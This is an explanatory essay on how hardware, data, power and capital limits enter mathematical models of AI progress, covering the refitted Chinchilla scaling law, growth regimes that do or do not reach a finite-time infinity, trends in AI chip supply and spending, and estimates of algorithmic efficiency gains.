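# Hardware and data limits in models of AI progress

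## The inputs to AI progress and the mathematics of growth

AI models improve because developers put more into making them and learn to get more out of what they put in. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, is a neural network, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training program tunes the parameters on text until the network predicts well what comes next. Building a better model takes chips, text and researchers' work. The supply of each has grown quickly for years, but there is some reason to doubt that each can keep growing at this pace. Economists and AI researchers have built mathematical models of what happens to progress when one of these supplies stops growing as quickly. Most of these mathematical models are based on ideas from the economics of innovation. They use a formula that links chips and text to the quality of a language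 model, and an equation for things whose growth depends on their own size.

### The inputs

"Compute" means arithmetic operations, either the number available for AI work or the number spent on it. Training compute makes a model. Experimental compute tests ideas, in trial runs that mostly never become products. Inference compute runs finished models, and it counts as a research input when those models write code or analyse results for the people building their successors. The same chips can do all of these jobs, and the split may surprise an outsider. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that in 2024 only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute went into final training runs. Experiments took the rest. The same paper supplies a convenient set of symbols:

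| Symbol | Quantity | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|
| T | Training compute | Work done by physical chips |
| E | Experimental compute | Work done by physical chips |
| K | Inference compute used for research | Work done by physical chips |
| D | Data | Text and other material to learn from |
| L | Research labour | People's working time |
| R | Research effort | L, E and K combined into one quantity |
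| A | Algorithmic efficiency | Ideas |
| C | Capability | What the finished model can do |

Algorithmic efficiency, A, is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If the compute needed halves, A doubles. A better method therefore works like extra chips, and the product of A and training compute, A × T, is called effective compute.

A chip that is busy with an experiment cannot train a model at the same time, and on a given design, twice the computing takes twice the chips and the electricity to run them. Research staff are limited in the same way. But once someone has found a better way to train models, the company can use it on every chip at no further cost, and a competitor who reads about it can use it too. Much of the argument over hardware limits is about how far growth in ideas can substitute for growth in chips.

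Data and AI labour are easy to copy, but the benefits of copying them are limited. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) uses formulas in which repeated tokens (words or pieces of words) give a model less useful information than new ones. A trained model is a file that its owner can copy at will, but each running copy needs its own inference compute. With a fixed stock of chips, a company can run more AI researchers only by reducing the compute each one uses or by taking chips away from other uses.

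### The scaling law

How much do chips and text buy? The standard answer is a formula that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted to more than 400 language models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters in size. It gives a model's loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token:

loss = ℓ₀ + a / N^u + b / D^v

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The other letters are fitted constants. They replace the original's E, A, B, α and β, which could be confused with the symbols for research inputs. The irreducible loss, ℓ₀, reflects the unpredictability of language, since even the best reader cannot be certain which word a writer will choose next. The middle term is the loss added by the network's limited size, and the last term is the loss added by the limited amount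 of training text.

Numbers make this less abstract. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from a figure in the original paper, refitted the formula and got

loss = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their findings by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its size penalty is 0.0815 and its data penalty is 0.0752, which bring its loss to about 1.974. If the network grew without limit while the text stayed fixed, the size penalty would approach zero but the data penalty would not change, so the loss would never fall below 1.892, however many chips were used.

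The returns also diminish steeply. Halving both penalties takes about 7.3 times the parameters and 6.7 times the text. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D operations, so it rises about 49-fold. But small differences in loss can matter considerably. Gopher, an earlier model, had 280 billion parameters but trained on only 300 billion tokens, using about as much compute as Chinchilla. The refitted formula puts Gopher's loss at 2.00, less than 0.03 above Chinchilla's, yet Chinchilla scored more than seven percentage points higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

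The refit was necessary because the original constants implied that the best use of a compute budget was about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas Chinchilla had 20, in line with two other methods in the same paper. Besiroglu and colleagues traced the discrepancy to rounding and to a fitting program that stopped too early, which the original team confirmed. The refitted constants give about 20, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds the same ratio under three ways of counting parameters. The individual constants are still imprecise (the constant 2085 has a standard error of 1293), so the shape of the curve is more reliable than any one of them.

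At the best split of compute between parameters and training text, ten times the compute calls for about 3.3 times the parameters and 3.1 times the text. A hundredfold increase in compute therefore needs a little under ten times the text. A developer who keeps adding chips but not text will move away from the best split.

The ratio of 20 is best only for minimising training loss on a fixed budget, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses. Developers often train small models on far more text because small models are cheap to run. For such very long runs, *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) finds that the formula overstates the benefit of additional text. Researchers still fit the formula, as *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) does alongside several rival forms. However, the formula describes only pretraining, the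 stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. For reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a score, Cunningham and colleagues note that comparable laws remain largely unpublished.

### Stocks, flows and elasticities

The scaling law does not include time. To describe how fast anything happens, a model must distinguish a stock, which is an amount that exists at a given moment, from a flow, which is an amount per unit of time. The chips in a data centre are a stock, and deliveries of new chips are a flow into it. Algorithmic efficiency, A, is a stock of accumulated know-how, and the improvements researchers make each month are the flow that raises it. That flow is usually written dA/dt, the rate of change of A.

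The growth rate is the flow divided by the stock. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Spread evenly over seven years, that is a factor of about 2.5 a year, or one doubling every nine months. Economists usually state growth rates as natural logarithms (here 0.94 a year) because the rates then add when the quantities multiply, so effective compute grows at the rate of A plus the rate of T.

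An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. If the output is the input raised to a power, the elasticity is that power. In the refitted scaling law, one percent more text lowers the data penalty by about 0.37 percent but the total loss by only 0.014 percent, because the data penalty is a small part of the total. An elasticity is therefore of little use unless the output is specified. Elasticities also multiply along a chain of causes. If one percent more of an input raises capability by half a percent, and one percent more capability speeds up research by half a percent, then one percent more of the input speeds up research by a quarter of a percent.

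### Three regimes of growth

Suppose that the speed at which algorithms improve depends on how good they already are. Better algorithms make better AI systems, which help with research; on the other hand, the easy improvements go first. The simplest equation that leaves room for either outcome is

dA/dt = k × A^p

where k is a constant and p is the elasticity of the flow of improvements with respect to the stock. Dividing by A gives the growth rate, k × A^(p−1), and everything turns on the sign of that exponent. If p is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises. If p is exactly 1, it never changes, and A grows exponentially. If p is above 1, each gain raises the growth rate itself.

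The case p = 2 is easy to follow by hand. Each doubling of A takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the second takes six months, the third three months, and the whole endless series adds up to two years. At that date A is infinite. The same happens for every p above 1, only later when p is close to 1. With the first doubling always set at one year, the equation gives:

| p | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for A to grow 1,024-fold | Date at which A is infinite |
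|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 75 years | Never |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 13.9 years | Never |
| 1 | 1 | 10 years | Never |
| 1.1 | 0.93 | 7.5 years | 14.9 years |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 years | 2 years |

When p is 0.5, growth slows, but A still eventually passes every level. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that diminishing returns of this form can never stop A from growing by themselves.

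The rows for 0.9 and 1.1 show why it is hard to predict long-run growth from a chart of early progress. The two cases behave very differently in the long run, yet the first five doublings take 5.8 years at 0.9 and 4.4 years at 1.1. Ord warns that behaviour near the border depends on very fine differences, while measurements of AI capability are rough.

He also shows that the division into three cases applies only to the power form. If dA/dt equals A times its own logarithm, A outgrows every exponential but never becomes infinite at a finite date. Whether progress is exponential also depends on how it is measured. If a quantity grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly, so two people can disagree about whether the same progress is exponential and both be right. Reaching infinity at a finite date depends less on the measure, because if A does so, its logarithm does too.

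### What an infinity means

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) published a famous equation of this type in *Doomsday*. They fitted a curve to 24 historical estimates of the world's population and found that it went to infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed. Exponential growth, the usual assumption for bacteria in a dish, never reaches infinity at a finite date. Hart (2026), in *News just in*, explains the paper's departure from the simple exponential by noting that people, unlike bacteria, can think. The logic resembles that of AI improving AI.

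Shendruk (2026) notes in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that on this curve the population would double about every 30 years in 1960, every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. Each doubling time is close to half the time left before the final date, which is characteristic of p = 2.

The actual world population grew from about 3 billion in 1960 to a little over 8 billion. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day, von Foerster's birthday, was a joke and that the estimate had a margin of five and a half years either way. The equation forecast the population fairly well for three decades and began to fail only around 1993, although population growth had peaked in the 1960s, as the paper came out. A total responds slowly to a change in its growth, so a forecast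 of the total can look accurate long after the mechanism behind it has stopped operating.

A larger population no longer led to faster growth, because people chose to have fewer children. Cohen objects that von Foerster did not allow for this. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, replies in effect that the discussion section of von Foerster's paper did expect social, biological or ecological limits to apply. Both can be right, because the equation did not include those limits.

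No physical quantity can become infinite, so if a model of AI progress predicts an infinity at some date, something the equation leaves out must take over before then. The date is at best an outer bound on how long the equation can hold. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes otherwise. He adds that such a model may still fit well over a short period in which capability rises enormously, just as an exponential fits the early part of an S-shaped curve. Some measures can become infinite, however. For example, the average time between a machine's failures becomes infinite if the machine stops failing.

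### Three ways to model a limit

If something has to take over, the modeller must decide how to represent it in the model. A scarce input such as chips or text can be represented in three ways.

The crudest way to model a limit on an input is to hold it constant and see how far everything else can go. Fixing the amount of text gave the loss of 1.892 that no network could beat. Cunningham and colleagues hold hardware and human labour constant when they define self-sustaining acceleration as a growth rate that keeps rising without any growth in those outside inputs. This assumption isolates what the feedback from AI to AI research can do on its own, and making it doesn't require believing that chip production is about to stop.

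A second option is to let the input keep growing, but more slowly, which delays progress instead of stopping it. If some capability needs 100 times today's training compute, with algorithms unchanged, reaching it takes a little over four years when compute triples every year and more than eleven when compute grows by 50% a year. Ord similarly distinguishes a limit on the level of A, which flattens the curve, from a limit on its growth rate, which turns an accelerating curve into an ordinary exponential that may still be very fast.

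The third kind of limit is a rising price. Any quantity of the input is available, but the price per unit rises as more is bought. Growth in spending splits into growth in price and growth in quantity, so a budget that triples while the price rises by half buys twice as much, and one that triples while the price triples buys nothing extra. With this kind of limit, a model can account for revenue from better AI paying for scarce chips, and for buyers switching to inputs that have stayed cheap. The limit is also hard to quantify. Cunningham and colleagues find no existing price index that suits AI research, where the price of compute falls rapidly and wages do not.

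Whether to model a limit as a fixed stock or as a price depends a good deal on the time span. A company's chip supply is nearly fixed over three months, whatever it is willing to pay, but over several years a shortage is more like a price because companies can pay for new factories. Existing human-written text is closer to a fixed stock over any time span, though companies can buy other kinds of new data.

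## How fast the supply of computing power can grow

Holding hardware fixed is useful in a model, but the actual supply of computing power has grown quickly. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated in January 2026 that the combined capacity of the world's AI chips had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. This capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100, a chip Nvidia released in 2022. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

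Epoch AI's estimates for related quantities vary widely. The hyperscalers in the last row are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which together hold about 71 percent of the world's AI compute.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of the largest language models | 5-fold | 5 months | Since 2020 |
| OpenAI's total computing power | 4-fold | 6 months | 2023 to 2025 |
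| Capacity of all AI chips | 3.3-fold | 7 months | Since 2022 |
| Capacity of the largest single data centre | 3.3-fold | 7 months | Since August 2024 |
| Capacity of the chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | 9 months | Since 2024 |
| Hyperscalers' capital spending | 1.7-fold | 16 months | Recent trend |

Quarterly sales, which add to the world's stock of chips, grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a buying rush. Epoch AI finds that they have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth may be slowing further, but the signs are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

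The stock of computing power eventually grows at the same rate as sales of computing power. The world's stock tripled in 2025. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock will grow 2.7-fold in 2026 and 2.6-fold in 2027. Even if sales had stopped growing at the end of 2025, hardware would have been far from fixed. The stock would still have grown by 67 percent in 2026 and 40 percent in 2027, ignoring chips that wear out.

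Over a few months, though, the world's supply is close to fixed. Epoch AI estimates that factories make the logic dies, which do the arithmetic, about 16 weeks before a finished chip ships. Installation can then take weeks or months. A single company can still gain chips in that time by taking over another company's. For example, in 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its rival xAI.

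### What multiplies into a training run

The compute of a training run, T, is a product of four things:

T = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of peak speed achieved × running time

An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second at a precision common in training. At 30 percent of that speed, 100,000 of them would take 39 days to do 10²⁶ operations.

Of the four factors, only the speed of chips and the number of them can keep growing for long. Doubling the running time every year would turn those 39 days into 20 months after four years. The share of peak speed can't exceed 100 percent, and *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15 to 35 percent for pretraining. Performance per chip has risen about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, so if sales of capacity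 grow 2.5-fold a year, the number of chips must be growing nearly 1.6-fold as well. The contribution of each factor varies from quarter to quarter. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped 65 percent more of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but twice the computing power, because the newer chips are faster.

Part of the past gain in speed came from using less precise numbers. Halving the precision roughly doubles a chip's output, and common formats have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4. There is little or no room to go lower.

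Spending data give a second estimate of how fast total computing power is growing. Computation per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years, which is growth of 1.32-fold a year. Capital spending has grown 1.7-fold a year, and multiplying the two rates gives growth of about 2.2-fold a year, slightly below the measured 2.5-fold.

Training runs can grow fivefold a year while the supply of chips grows two- or threefold, because a developer can take a larger share of the world's chips and put a larger share of its own chips into one run. Developers have clearly done the first. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, yet it used only 10 to 15 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. Epoch AI gives an example in which the top two companies start with 20 percent and quadruple their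 compute every year while the world's stock triples. They reach 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent within five, after which they can grow only as fast as the whole industry.

The fivefold figure is less certain than it looks. Epoch AI gives a 90 percent interval of four- to sixfold, and the largest run it knows of is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. The others may have used more, but outsiders had typically guessed too high. GPT-5 had already used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI treats this as an exception to OpenAI's habit of scaling up about 100-fold per generation. These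 companies had far more chips than before, but they were using them for things other than larger training runs.

### How companies divide their compute

Much of the rest goes to research. Final training runs took an estimated tenth or so of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, but that estimate covered only one company in one year, so Denain and Wu looked for other examples. They found two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, that had disclosed their spending on research compute before listing in Hong Kong in January 2026. They estimated the cost of each published model's final run from the number of operations it took and the price of renting chips, and matched those costs to spending one quarter earlier.

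| Company | Spending on research compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6 percent |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6 percent |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3 percent |

The remainder paid for trial runs, artificial training data, basic research and unreleased models. MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on a single video model, whose cost Denain and Wu can only estimate at between $5 million and $51 million. Without that model's family, the share falls to about 12 percent, but this is an underestimate, because the total still includes the family's experiments. All the shares measure spending. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of computing operations than of spending.

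Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments because they can copy what already works. MiniMax fits that expectation and Z.ai doesn't, but three companies are too few to draw a conclusion.

For the growth models, the main consequence is that T and experimental compute, E, can grow at different rates. A company that raises the share of final runs from 10 to 20 percent doubles T without buying more chips, and it gives up only a ninth of its experiments. A chip shortage therefore may not affect the size of training runs for some time. But a company can double that share only a few times, and the lost experiments slow the growth of algorithmic efficiency. Inference for research, K, uses the same chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, has recently doubled about every month. The supply of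 chips doesn't grow that fast, so if this continues, K will have to take chips from other uses.

### Chips, packaging and memory

An AI chip combines logic dies with stacks of fast memory in a single package. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic dies. Packaging and memory therefore limited production. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips, does not publish its packaging capacity. Industry estimates put it at around 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 37,500 a year later and 70,000 at the end of 2025.

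The supply of computing power is growing nearly fivefold in two years, but it still lags behind demand, which raises prices. Demand from AI raised memory prices for makers of phones, cars and game consoles in 2025, and the price of renting an AI chip for an hour rose by about 30 percent in the early months of 2026. If factories keep expanding at this rate, shortages of packaging or memory should delay the growth of the stock of computing power by a year or two rather than end it.

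Logic dies may be the harder limit later on. AI uses 12 percent of production, so it could use about eight times as many dies before nothing was left for phones and other computers. With 1.6 times as many chips each year, AI would reach that point in a little under five years if total production stays flat, and sooner if each chip needs more silicon. Further growth would then require new fabrication plants, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that the most advanced plants need. The supply of logic dies comes closest to capping the stock, but probably not before about 2030.

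### Power and local opposition

Chips do more work per watt and per dollar every year, and both measures improve at about the same rate. A dollar of new chips therefore needs roughly as much electricity as before, so demand for power grows with spending. OpenAI's data centres grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and the company has forecast low double-digit gigawatts for 2027.

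The International Energy Agency expects slower growth worldwide. Its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 projects that data centres will double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities accounting for about three quarters of the increase, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. That share is about 43 gigawatts of continuous demand. As an illustration, if AI facilities drew 20 gigawatts in 2025 and computation per watt improves by a third each year, AI compute could grow about 1.7-fold a year under this projection, well below the recent rate.

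So either the projection is too low or many companies will miss their plans. The agency expects at least some to miss them, because planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what local grids can now support. But these limits are local, and developers can build elsewhere. Anthropic, for example, is using five sites of 168 to 430 megawatts each for one expansion, from several developers who already had land, permits and power connections. The largest single sites are also growing. According to Epoch AI, the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Limited power seems to delay projects by several years in some places and raise prices elsewhere, and to cap growth only where a company insists on one enormous site.

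Voters can add to the delay. On 3 November 2026 they sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures across ten US states, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. Opponents cite utility bills, water use and air pollution. If a town blocks a project for good, the developer can still build in another, so these votes too mostly delay growth in the world's stock of chips and make it more expensive. That would change if whole states or countries also blocked data centres.

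### Capital and revenue

Money is one of the limits that make further growth more expensive. Wall Street's consensus forecast of AI capital spending in 2026 rose from roughly $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). Even so, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) found that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet demand. The hyperscalers' spending has grown by about 70 percent a year and their operating cash flow by 23 percent, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that spending overtakes cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. If both trends continued for two more years, outside investors would have to supply nearly half the money. Alphabet, Google's parent, has already raised $85 billion in equity, according to The Decoder.

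Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion. Lenders charged 8.5 percent on the part that depended on Anthropic's payments and the value of the chips, and 5.75 percent on a much larger part that Broadcom, the supplier, had promised to support. Broadcom's promise explains only part of the difference, because the lenders who charged the lower rate are also repaid first. At those rates, financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of computing power.

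Lenders are counting on revenue, however. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that OpenAI's annualised revenue had tripled in a year, to over $40 billion in August 2026. By the end of November it was about $50 billion and had barely changed in two months, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Two months is too short a period to prove much, but a long pause in growth would raise the price of capital fairly quickly.

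In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI concluded that training compute could probably keep growing at its historical rate until at least 2030 if investors paid for the infrastructure, according to a later Epoch AI essay. Investors have paid so far. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that hyperscalers' capital spending has quadrupled since GPT-4 came out in 2023, in line with another of the institute's projections. It is much less clear whether training runs have kept pace. Fivefold growth since Grok 4 came out in July 2025 would put the largest run at nearly 5 × 10²⁷ operations by now, but Epoch AI has little data on closed models after early 2025, and Kaplan's figures suggest that some leading developers have not tried to stay on the trend. The forecast was about what is feasible, and it has held up in that respect for the first two of its six years.

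### The size of the economy

Spending on AI can't outgrow the economy forever. Epoch AI expected AI capital spending to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of the world's output. If it grows by 70 percent a year while the economy grows by 3 percent, it will pass 10 percent of output in under five years and exceed all output in a little over nine. If it triples every year, which is roughly what fourfold growth in compute a year requires, it will pass 10 percent in just over two years. Once spending grows only as fast as the economy, compute would grow by that 3 percent plus the improvement in computation per dollar, or about 1.36-fold a year. It would then take more than two years to double, instead of seven to nine months.

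In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) converted OpenAI's spending forecasts into computing operations. They found that the company's computing power would grow at close to the historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. In their model, this slowdown delays some capabilities by years.

But AI may change the economy it depends on. Epoch AI's essay analyzes this using the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input replaces another. When something becomes cheaper and easily replaces other inputs, buyers spend a larger share of their income on it. Computers followed this pattern until 2000, when spending on computing infrastructure was about 1 percent of US output. The share then fell even as computing kept getting cheaper, possibly because most people who wanted a computer already had one. AI might follow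 the same path, in which case spending would level off long before the size of the economy limited it. However, if AI can do most human work, businesses would have reason to spend on compute what they now spend on wages. Wages are about 60 percent of US output, and spending on computing hardware was about 0.6 percent when the essay came out, so hardware spending would have room to rise 100-fold.

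Some of that room is already gone. The expected $1 trillion equals about 3 percent of US output, although companies spend it worldwide and partly on buildings. Going from 3 to 60 percent would be a 20-fold increase, which takes about six years if spending grows 70 percent a year. Raising the share would therefore delay the limit by some years, unless output itself grows much faster. The essay argues that it could, citing analyses in which full automation raises growth above 30 percent a year. Even with 30 percent growth, once the share stops rising, compute would grow only about 1.7-fold a year if chips kept improving at their past rate. To sustain 2.5-fold growth, the economy would have to grow about 90 percent a year, or AI would have to make chips cheaper much faster than people have.

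## Effective compute: what efficiency gains add to a fixed stock of chips

If the supply of chips slows down, developers can still use the chips they have more efficiently. Effective compute, A × T, counts such improvements as if they were extra chips. Suppose training a 2026 model took 10²⁵ operations (T), and a developer using the best methods of 2023 would have needed 27 times as many to match it. Relative to 2023, A is then 27, and the model's effective compute is 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations. A has no absolute scale, so effective compute is defined only relative to a reference year. It also counts only the run that made the model, not the experiments that led to the better methods.

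### Efficiency inside the scaling law

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, built this idea into the scaling law. They assumed that better methods make each parameter and each token of text go further, at a steady exponential rate:

loss = ℓ₀ + a / (N × e^(mt))^u + b / (D × e^(nt))^v

Here t is the number of years since the reference date, and m and n are the yearly growth rates of parameter efficiency and data efficiency. The effective number of parameters is N × e^(mt), and effective data is D × e^(nt). Both grow even if the physical N and D stay fixed. Since T is roughly 6 × N × D, effective compute is T × e^((m+n)t), so A grows at the rate m + n. For example, if effective parameters doubled every 20 months and effective data every 15, A would double about every 8.6 months.

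If a developer has a fixed stock of chips and A triples every year, effective compute is 3 times its starting value after one year, 9 times after two and 27 times after three. The refitted scaling law gives Chinchilla a loss of about 1.974. If the developer retrains Chinchilla after three years with the same number of parameters and the same amount of text, and the gains are split equally between the two, effective parameters and effective text each grow 5.2-fold and the loss falls to about 1.904. This drop is more than twice the difference in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla.

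A fixed stock of chips would still delay progress considerably. If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency (A) grows threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and a capability that needs 1,000 times today's effective compute arrives in about two and a half years. If only A grows, it takes a little over six years. This calculation assumes that A would keep tripling every year after the stock of chips stopped growing, and that a gain in efficiency is always as useful as an equal gain in hardware.

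### Estimating the rate

Ho and colleagues estimated m and n from published test results. They collected scores for more than 400 language models on three standard collections of text, and 231 of these models had a usable score and a known date, size and amount of training text. They compared about 90 versions of the formula by how well each predicted models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, A doubles every 8.4 months (95 percent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is 2.7-fold growth a year (1.8- to 6.3-fold).

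Small differences in the annual rate compound quickly. The paper's best-known figure, a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, corresponds to roughly threefold growth a year, whereas 2.7-fold annual growth over the same period gives a gain of about 7,400-fold. Ho and colleagues warn that they did not directly observe a gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data.

Their main difficulty was that newer models were usually also larger, which makes it hard to separate the effect of better methods from that of larger training runs. The formula also assumes that every developer has equally good methods in a given year. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction. In a later essay published by Epoch AI, one of the paper's authors calls the criticism potentially devastating and says that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times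 slower.

A simpler approach is to pick a level of capability, find successive models that reached it with less compute, and fit a trend line through them. This needs fewer assumptions, but individual models can strongly affect the result. GPT-5, for instance, came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to a 244-million-fold gain in a year. Because single comparisons can imply such implausible rates, researchers use the median over many capability levels.

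The Epoch AI essay collects the main estimates. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) adds a guess that progress is about 4.5-fold a year on useful tasks such as software engineering, and somewhat under threefold a year on pretraining loss alone.

| Estimate | What it covers | Growth of A per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining, to 2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
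| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | Mostly pretraining | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| *What's going on with AI progress and trends* | All training | 4.5-fold | Not given |
| Ho and others (2025) | Mostly pretraining | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Epoch AI's essay | All training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Scher (2025) | Catching up with existing models | 16-fold | 2 to 200 |

The first row's range uses updated data, so it is wider than the original. Scher's range is for his overall guess of 20-fold, which is slightly above his median result. Ho and others also got 10-fold and 20-fold with two other methods.

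Some of this disagreement is about which gains to count. Estimates based on pretraining loss miss the gains from post-training, which includes reinforcement learning and other work on a model that has already learned from text. On some difficult benchmarks, early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved as much as they would have with ten times the training compute. But their longer answers take more inference compute, which leaves less of a fixed stock of chips for other uses.

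Catching up is also easier than leading, because a follower can train a small model on the output of a large one, its "teacher". This technique is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with about 3 percent of the teacher's training compute. Most estimates include only the small model's compute, so the gain looks like better software even though someone had to train the teacher first. Distillation does not give the leading developer a model better than its best teacher. Rates of 16- or 20-fold are therefore better evidence of how soon a competitor can match a model than of how far a leader with fixed chips could advance.

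Developers can also tune models to well-known benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is. The Epoch AI essay's best guess of tenfold a year allows for all of this, but its 80 percent interval is 2- to 50-fold. Three years at those rates would multiply the effective compute of a fixed stock of chips by 8 to 125,000.

### Anthropic's account

Companies know their own training compute, which outsiders mostly have to guess. In a December 2026 article, Kaplan put most of that year's Claude models below 10²⁶ operations and wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, made the same point the day the article came out. According to the Taiwanese newspaper report *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (自由時報, 2026), he wrote that better training methods let models reach a higher level with the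 same compute or less.

Kaplan went further, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the article. He thought a developer might in future stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ operations, even if it did not limit the pace of its own research.

Kaplan also published Anthropic's pretraining losses. The loss was 0.279 for three successive models released between June 2024 and February 2025, yet their scores on the company's combined capability index rose from 130 to 140.5. An estimate of A based on loss would have shown no progress over that period. The loss then fell to 0.250 by April 2026, to 0.237 for Fable 5.2 (the strongest released model), and to 0.225 for an internal model in November.

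OpenAI's figures show a similar change of pace. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss on a fixed sample of its own code fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026), Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, though thezvi doubts this. The sample was small, and during the period OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens. Even if the acceleration is real, the loss alone doesn't show how much of it came from better methods and how much from larger runs.

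Kaplan's evidence on that split is better because it includes a ceiling on training compute. If most runs stayed under 10²⁶ operations while capability rose quickly, growth in T can't explain much of the rise. But T covers only one use of a company's chips. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and Anthropic was adding chips quickly throughout 2026. Its experience suggests that progress can continue without larger training runs, but it doesn't show whether progress can continue without more chips, because Anthropic has not tried that.

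### Gains that depend on scale

So far A has been a single number that multiplies any amount of compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested whether that is true. They write the gain from a new method as f(T), where the new method needs compute T / f(T) to produce a model as good as the old method produces with compute T. If f is the same for every T, the method works exactly like extra chips. If f rises with T, a developer gets the full benefit only by buying more chips as well.

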